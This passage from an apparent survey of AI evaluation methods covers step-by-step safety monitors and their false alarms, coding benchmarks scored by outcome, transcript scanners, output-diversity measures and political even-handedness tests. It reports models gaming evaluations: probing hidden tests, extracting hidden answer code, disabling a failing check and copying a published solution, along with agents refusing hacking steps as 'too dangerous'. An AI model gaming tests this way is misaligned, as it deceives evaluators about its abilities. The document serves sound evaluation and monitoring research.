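Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that extra context made the AI judge more likely to raise an alarm but no better at telling real problems from false ones. The judge made two more detections and raised three more false alarms, a change too small to show whether they are right.

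SafetyDrift's lead also doesn't show that following the agent's actions helped, because the monitor has access to the type of task, which almost determined the outcome. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of 186 violating runs (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe ones (12%). That is about as good as the monitor.

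The labels favour the monitor as well. For 85% of steps, the labels and the monitor's verdicts come from the same kind of fixed rules about tools and file sensitivity, which don't examine what an email says. If an agent removes all customer details before it sends a summary, the run still counts as a violation, and a judge that correctly passes the email is scored as having missed it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. Their claim that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation follows from a model that has no state for finishing the task. Of the system administration runs, 96% ended without a violation.

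Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, provide a cleaner test of whether scorers use the rest of a run. They describe a user who asks an agent to review an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, and no message looks harmful, but the user never authorised a payment. For their test, they selected pairs of runs with identical messages and final actions. The runs in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made one run unsafe and the other safe.

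Three guard models, which are trained to label content as safe or unsafe, received the complete runs. They gave the unsafe run in each tool pair the higher risk score no more often than chance, but ranked more than 70% of pairs correctly when the difference was openly harmful content. Jiao and Anderson could rank up to 94% of the tool pairs correctly from the guards' internal activations, so the activations reflected context that the risk scores did not.

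### Stopping a run in time

Judging the whole run could catch the confidential summary, but only after the agent has sent it. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations of finished runs for this delay. Their benchmark instead reveals the run to a monitor one step at a time and tests its decisions about whether to interrupt, when to do so, and what the risk is.

The benchmark contains 1,139 runs on subjects such as cooking, laboratory work and digital tools. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Each run has two marked steps, the first visible sign of risk (t_es) and the trigger (t_trigger), where continuing would cause irreversible harm. An interruption at step t̂ is well timed if

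t_es ≤ t̂ < t_trigger

In one run, the first sign of danger is a notice that some files are tagged "critical asset", and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. To prevent the deletion without stopping ordinary work, a monitor has to interrupt after the notice appears and before the command runs.

GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, interrupted within the window and named the right type of risk in only 40.7% of runs. The average was 28.2%. On average, models interrupted too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped an agent that was heating cooking oil when the oil was merely hot, in round 6. The danger of splattering began in round 9.

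The 40.7% depends on naming the right type of risk as well as on timing, although Sun and colleagues present it as a measure of timing alone. GPT-4o interrupted too early in 31% of runs and too late in under 1%. In another 27% or so, it named the wrong type of risk or possibly never interrupted. GPT-4o, the best model, had also marked the windows, so it was partly matching its own judgement, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro annotated them independently and human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the final annotations.

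The benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate for harmless runs because every run contains a hazard. The monitor also doesn't receive the user's instructions, so it can't determine whether the user authorised a payment or a deletion. Some interruptions that count as early may therefore be sensible given the information it has.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to the data developers use to train monitors. A label on a whole run shows that something went wrong, but not which step called for intervention or which earlier evidence justified it. If a monitor correctly lets step 2 proceed but misses a violation at step 9, a single training penalty for the whole run also applies to the correct decision at step 2.

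Gu and colleagues mark three steps in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk (s), the action that breaks the rule (b), and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm (h), with s ≤ b ≤ h. Their monitor receives the task, the access policy and the earlier steps, and can let the run continue, ask for clarification or stop the run. In training, the monitor is rewarded for continuing before s. Between s and b, asking for clarification earns the highest reward, and at h only stopping is rewarded. Training compares each decision with others made at the same point in the same run, so a later mistake doesn't affect the reward for an earlier decision.

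They tested monitors on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. A run counts as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 47.0% | 80.9% |

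ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which Gu and colleagues classify as monitors of whole runs, missed the fewest violations but flagged most safe runs. Llama Guard, which judges whether text is harmful, missed nearly half the violations. The two general-purpose models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, had the best overall balance.

Gu and colleagues also matched 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. A monitor can't get both runs right by reacting to the task's subject, so getting both right is better evidence that its verdicts reflect what the agent did. Qwen3-4B got both right in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55.0%. StepSafe-4B, which they trained from Qwen3-4B, got both right in 75.5% and flagged both in 16.5%.

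### How false alarms accumulate

When one alarm is enough to flag a run, false alarms accumulate over its steps, as they do over the facts in a claim. If a monitor wrongly flags each safe step with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a safe run of n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, its errors are independent, and one flagged step flags the whole run, it will flag about 63% of safe 100-step runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). It will flag only about 8% of safe eight-step runs, so testing it on short runs can greatly understate its false-alarm rate on long ones. To flag no more than 5% of safe 100-step runs, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 1,950.

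In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, the judge that saw one action at a time flagged 38% of the safe runs. If those runs had the average length of 8.3 steps, the judge wrongly flagged about 6% of steps. At that rate, it would flag almost every safe run of 100 steps.

Real errors are rarely independent. A monitor that reacts to the words "customer database" may flag the same harmless run many times and not flag others at all. With an average false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the share of safe 100-step runs it flags could be as low as 1%, if all the alarms fall in the same few runs, or as high as 100%, if every run has exactly one. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from a per-step rate, so they need to count flagged runs directly, as Gu and colleagues do.

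The accumulation also inflates detection rates. A monitor that flags 1% of steps at random will flag 63% of unsafe 100-step runs at least once. Gu and colleagues correct for this with Youden's J, which adds the share of unsafe runs flagged to the share of safe runs never flagged and subtracts 1. The random monitor scores 0.63 + 0.37 − 1 = 0. On their benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 0.64 and AgentDoG scores 0.35, although AgentDoG misses fewer violations.

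An evaluator could require two alarms before counting a run as flagged. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this would reduce the share of safe 100-step runs flagged from 63% to 26%. But a monitor that correctly raised its only alarm at the email with the confidential summary would get no credit.

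## Task results scored without the record of how they were reached

Safety monitors judge what an agent does along the way, but tests of what an agent can do usually check only the end result. In this method, called outcome scoring, a program runs the finished code or compares the final answer with an answer key, then records a pass or a fail.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench scores an agent's final code without the record of how the agent produced it. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass on a correct fix, and the second checks that nothing else has broken. The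 agent succeeds only if every test passes.

This verdict leaves out how the agent arrived at its code. An agent that works out a fix can submit the same code as one that copies it from a website. The verdict also leaves out the project the code must fit into, which has its own conventions and documentation, and people who will have to maintain the result.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same agent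 setup, and the estimate depended on how it counted those runs:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper limit for the middle one is more than five years of full-time work. The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Under the standard rule, as Transformer points out, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but it is far ahead if cheating counts as success.

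METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its expected limits. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The final submission in such cases can be identical to an honest solver's, so a reviewer has to check the commands and earlier submissions to tell whether the solver cheated.

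METR's post on Sol doesn't describe how it found the cheating, though it mentions that OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR's earlier work gives some idea of how it detects cheating. Its *MALT* (2025) reports that the organisation had begun using AI monitors to look for behaviour that might affect its results. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR combined three detection methods in its evaluation of GPT-5. Detection errors affect the estimate because missed cheating counts as a success and a run wrongly flagged as cheating counts as a failure.

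Even perfect detection would leave a question open, which is whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at tasks of similar length, with h honest successes, c successes by cheating and f failures. If it could have solved a share r of the cheated tasks honestly, its real success rate is

(h + r × c)/n

Each of METR's rules amounts to a guess about r. Counting cheating as failure sets r to 0, and counting it as success sets r to 1. Discarding the cheated runs gives h/(h + f), which assumes the agent would have done as well on the cheated tasks as on the rest. With 3 honest successes, 4 cheats and 3 failures, the three rules give 30%, 70% and 50%. METR's calculation covers tasks of many lengths and is more complicated, but it also depends on r. The lowest estimate is closest to the truth if Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, but is too low if Sol cheats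 because cheating is quicker.

Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would estimate r more directly. METR instead judged Sol's abilities from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. METR believes the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

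### Other ways to pass without doing the task

Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of information that gives away the solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the task intends. CAISI searched its records of past evaluations and found both, as NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes:

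- Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 found a published walkthrough online and submitted the string it contained.
- CVE-Bench asks the agent to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding.
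- On SWE-bench Verified, a vetted selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, o4-mini had to fix a bug that caused a check in the code to fail. It disabled the check.

A programmer who read o4-mini's final code could notice the missing check. Reading GPT-5's answer to the puzzle more closely wouldn't help, because the string was correct.

Successful cheating was rare in these records. CAISI found it in 0.3% of Cybench runs, about 0.3% of SWE-bench Verified runs and 4.8% of runs on its own version of CVE-Bench. People confirmed each reported case but may have missed others, so these rates are lower bounds. The rates also differed between models. All five cases of gaming the tests that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, one of the five models tested. They made up about 1% of the 498 problems it attempted. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried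 to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Outcome scoring records such attempts as ordinary failures.

### Automatic tests compared with code review

Code that legitimately passes its tests can also be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged none ready for the project to adopt.

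Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests anyway, so only four show what the tests missed:

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

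Apart from the core function, submissions that passed had about as many faults as those that failed. METR estimated that each of the four that passed would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. But with such a tiny sample, all four would fall short one time in 16 even if half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to adopt. The reviewers were also not the projects' developers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

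METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a much stronger test. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models across 95 issues, without knowing who or what had written them. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier.

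Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treats this rate as a measure of noise in their decisions and divides every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

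The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one. METR warns that some reviewers may have recognised the human changes, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse. The maintainers also agreed to overlook missing tests, which could make the models look better, since missing tests were the most common fault in code that passed in METR's earlier study.

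Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the change didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for instance, it was too long or ignored the project's conventions). The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to resolve the issue. Claude Opus 4 mostly replaced changes that failed the tests with changes that failed only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. An average pass rate hides these differences, which a developer choosing a model would want to know.

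The models may have been capable of acceptable work despite these results. Each had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after review, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and there is little evidence on newer ones. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

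One response is to write the maintainers' standards into the benchmark, as the AI company Cognition did with FrontierCode, released in June 2026 (AI Beat, 2026). More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks, and each task has a scoring guide written by a maintainer of the project it comes from.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Automatic tests also fail work that should pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

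In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of the solution that a correct fix doesn't need. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

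The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still a lot given that three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates during selection. If all 82 were impossible, an honest agent could score at most 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it, which suggests that the model remembered the real fix from its training data. A flawed test can therefore rank a model that remembers the answer above one that works out a correct answer. In the results, this pass looks like any other, and OpenAI could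 explain it only because it had the model's reasoning.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue (3.7%). But OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers decided whether a particular rejected change was acceptable. A change can fail an unfair test and also be bad. METR's sample also covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and was small enough that the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 19%.

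OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

### Reading transcripts at scale

A transcript records how a run reached its result, but a large evaluation produces thousands of transcripts, many too long for anyone to read in full, so evaluators use software to search them. AISI built one such tool, Inspect Scout, with the company Meridian Labs. Its users write "scanners", which take part or all of a transcript and return a structured result, such as a yes or no, a category or a count. A scanner can be a simple keyword search or a set of instructions for an AI judge.

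Dubois and colleagues used Scout to find out why models had done unexpectedly badly on hacking puzzles. They read some of the transcripts and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or give up halfway. Outcome scoring had recorded both as failures, as if the agents had tried and been unable to solve the puzzle. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers had an AI judge sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal.

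To check the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner almost always agreed about whether a transcript contained a refusal (an F1 score of 0.998) and chose the same category 99.0% of the time. This agreement is less conclusive than it looks, because only one person did the labelling, and after seeing the results the researchers changed the definition of indirect refusal and compared the scanner with their labels again. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and Dubois and colleagues say that AI scanners detect explicit signs of cheating better than subtle ones.

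The scanner received complete transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later, and a judge that stopped at the first refusal would put that transcript in the wrong category. But AI judges can overlook details in long texts, so evaluators usually split the transcript into pieces. They then need to know which behaviours are visible within a single piece. A failed command is, but a plan that contradicts an earlier one may not be, because the two plans can fall in different pieces.

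CAISI's tool for detecting cheating supplies more context. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), it gives several AI judges the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. Each judge reports any cheating it finds, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and cites the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can check them quickly. In the published results, a run counts as a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

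According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the judges struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged legitimate puzzle solutions as cheating. Their reliability "improved significantly" once CAISI gave them the intended solutions, though NIST publishes no figures for this.

METR checks its monitors against MALT, a collection of hand-reviewed transcripts. Some show agents exploiting the scoring or deliberately underperforming. Others, which METR has confirmed to be harmless, serve as controls.

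Reading transcripts can also reveal faults in the evaluation, and Dubois and colleagues cite two cases. The developers of Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research group Transluce, reported that error messages in the safety benchmark AgentHarm contained a folder name that revealed to the model that it was being tested. Log analysis for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which provides shared infrastructure for testing agents, found agents stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Dubois and colleagues also cite the leaderboard as an example of how to check such findings against human judgement.

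### What outcome scoring does well

Outcome scoring has practical advantages over transcript and code review. As METR notes, tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. Another laboratory can also run the same tests on the same code and should get the same verdict. Code review is much less consistent. The maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human changes their projects had once accepted. Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how much an AI scanner's verdicts vary when it rereads the same transcript.

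A test of the outcome also passes an agent that breaks into the server through the right vulnerability using a method nobody had thought of. A reviewer who compares the run with a model solution may find that method suspicious. Rules about method can also exclude legitimate approaches. NIST found that its instructions for CVE-Bench, which forbade agents to look up additional details of the vulnerability, were broad enough to rule out downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do.

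This advantage depends on how the test is written. The test that required a function called "get_annotation" checked a detail of the method, so it rejected unusual solutions just as a rigid reviewer would.

Evaluators can keep the outcome as the main score and use transcripts to decide which results to trust. NIST suggests that if cheating is rare, people can find and remove the affected runs afterwards. If it is common, an AI judge can check all runs during scoring and mark those that break the rules as failures. CAISI also rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to let agents download the source code and to state that bringing down the server without using the specified vulnerability counts as a failure. With the clearer rules, the AI judges raised fewer false alarms.

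## Properties that show only across several outputs

An evaluator can detect unequal treatment of opposing requests, or contradictions between related answers, only by collecting several outputs and comparing them, as with the repetition in the fifty lighthouse-keeper stories.

### Why averages cannot measure variety

Suppose a model gives output x with probability p(x), and a scorer gives that output the score s(x). The model's average score is

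Σ p(x) s(x)

This is linear in the probabilities. If an evaluator mixes two models' outputs half and half, the mixture's average score lies exactly halfway between theirs. The chance that two independent outputs match is

Σ p(x)²

which is not linear, because it multiplies each probability by itself.

One model might always give the same story idea, and another might pick among ten ideas with equal probability. If every idea deserves 8 out of 10, both models average 8. But two outputs from the first model always match, while two from the second match with probability 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

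A better scorer can't fix this. If ten models, each stuck on a different one of the ten ideas, all get the same average score, the varied model must get that score too, because its outputs are an even mixture of theirs. Awarding points for originality doesn't help, because a model can earn them by repeating the one idea that the scorer rates most original. Training a model only on such scores therefore doesn't reward it for varying its outputs. Win rates from pairwise scoring have the same limitation when the opponent stays fixed.

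To measure variety, a scorer has to compare outputs with each other. If n_i of n outputs express idea i, the share of pairs that match estimates the chance of a match:

Σ n_i(n_i − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Few benchmarks collect the multiple outputs needed to measure these properties. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% scored only one output per prompt.

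### Counting different answers

NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts that should get different answers from different people. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same.

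Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The number of groups is the model's variety score.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. The highest scores came from the smallest models in two families, Gemma 2 2B (5.66) and Llama 3.2 1B (6.74). These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are for an older generation. Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers varied more than those of most models. Three leading models roughly matched them when each model could see its previous answers and had to give a different one. The models could therefore produce varied answers, but separate users who asked the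 same question would not have received that variety.

The classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of the 100 remaining pairs according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix. If it misjudged one pair in five, independently and in both directions, a model that gave one idea ten times would average about 2 groups instead of 1, and a model that gave ten different ideas would average about 5.5 instead of 10. Some published scores fall outside this range, so the real errors must follow another pattern, but errors of this size could hide large differences between models.

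Variety without quality is also easy to produce, since random strings of letters almost never match. The benchmark's second score, called utility, accounts for this. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, and that a repeated idea is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

Here k is the number of answers, new_i is 1 if answer i expresses a new idea and 0 otherwise, and u_i is that answer's quality, rated from 1 to 10 by an AI judge. Llama 3.2 1B had the most varied answers but a utility of 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility, at 4.63, so its varied answers were not all bad.

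How much variety counts relative to quality depends on p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. With that value, a model that repeats one idea rated 8 scores about 1.8, slightly less than a model that gives ten different ideas rated 2 each. With p at 0.5, the repetitive model scores 4.0, well above the other model.

### How similar models are to each other

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked whether different models also give the same answers as each other. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, rather than sorting the responses into ideas. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated text.

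In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models on average. In one case, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues gave only a rough reference point, the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison using many of the original responses. They paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70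 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a plot of responses to "Write a metaphor about time", with two prominent groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In responses from 43 models from the original study, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the responses were, if anything, more concentrated than that description implied.

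People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, so different people might repeat the same metaphors too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people for comparison but dropped them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in an existing dataset written by volunteers. They compared about three human answers to each of 390 prompts, in 13 languages, with 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models:

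| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. There, the models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and a shared chatbot style could make them more similar even if they shared no ideas. Cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and different people, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for different models.

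One-word answers avoid most of these problems, because a program can check whether two words are the same. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The models range from GPT-3.5 to recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and most answered 96 prompts eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, so two answers picked at random match at least 90% of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90). In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

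This is good evidence that models share default answers, but weaker evidence about stories or advice. The one-word rule also changes the answers in some categories. The most common painter was Picasso with the rule and Van Gogh without it, although "oak" stayed at 95%.

Parikh also scores each model on how unusual its answers are. The score is the average of −log₂ of each answer's estimated probability among the other models' answers, so an answer that makes up half of those answers scores about 1, and one that makes up an eighth scores about 3. Because the score averages over single outputs, it doesn't show repetition within a model. Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese eight times out of eight, and each choice counts as unusual. Parikh therefore reports the share of distinct answers separately.

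### When measures of similarity disagree

Whether models are becoming more alike depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between different models' embeddings fell by 10%, which suggests convergence, but when the researchers used the same embedding model to match responses sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%.

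People rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, to test which measure was closer to human judgement. The ratings correlated at 0.417 with whole-response embeddings and 0.606 with sentence matching. With 90 pairs, the size of that difference is uncertain, but it gives some reason to trust the sentence-level result more. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

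The evidence about repetition within a model is more consistent. Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of variation, covering wording, grammar and layout as well as meaning. Variation within a model changed significantly on 22 of them, and on 17 of those 22 it was lower in newer models.

A change in prompt can also increase one kind of variety without increasing another. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, the number of independent directions in which a model's embeddings varied rose by 66%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The effective number is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), and equals n when n ideas are equally common. The new prompt may have changed the wording more than the ideas, although the language model that labelled the ideas also marked many more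 responses as unclassifiable.

### Equal treatment of opposing requests

Suppose a user asks a model to argue that the voting age should be 16, and it writes three careful paragraphs. A scorer who sees only this essay has no reason to object. But if the model answers the opposite request with four bullet points and a warning about bias, it has treated the two sides unequally, and a scorer can see this only by comparing the two responses.

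Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind. It contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help, such as an essay or a joke, from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the responses on three criteria:

- Even-handedness. Both responses should be helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
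- Opposing perspectives. The response should acknowledge the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals. The model should help with the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of responses. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

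Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions. Its own models had the system prompt (standing instructions) from its chatbot, which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions, although Gemini came first without any. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Both results can be true, because the companies used different tests and compared GPT-5 with different models.

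Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded its own responses. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But the models' closer agreement may come from a shared bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

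The test's averages can also hide unequal treatment. Across 100 pairs, a model that refuses ten requests from one side and none from the other has the same 5% refusal rate as a model that refuses five from each. The first model's refusals would lower its even-handedness score, but that score doesn't show which side the model favours. If 10% of pairs are uneven, the score is 90% whether the model always favours the same side or favours each side half the time. To find that out, an evaluator has to record which side the model favoured in each uneven pair and compare the totals.

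Helping both sides equally is also only one meaning of political fairness. A model can write equally good arguments for both sides and still favor one whenever a user asks it to choose. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give very different results.

Choosing mirrored prompts also takes judgement. The opposite of "argue for raising the minimum wage" could be to argue for keeping, lowering or abolishing it, and a model may handle these differently. When the evidence strongly favours one side, equally strong answers would mislead one of the users. Whether a model passes also depends on how many features have to match. Anthropic notes that few models would pass if "although" had to appear at the same point in both responses, while a test that compared only length would miss loaded wording.

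### Contradictions between related answers

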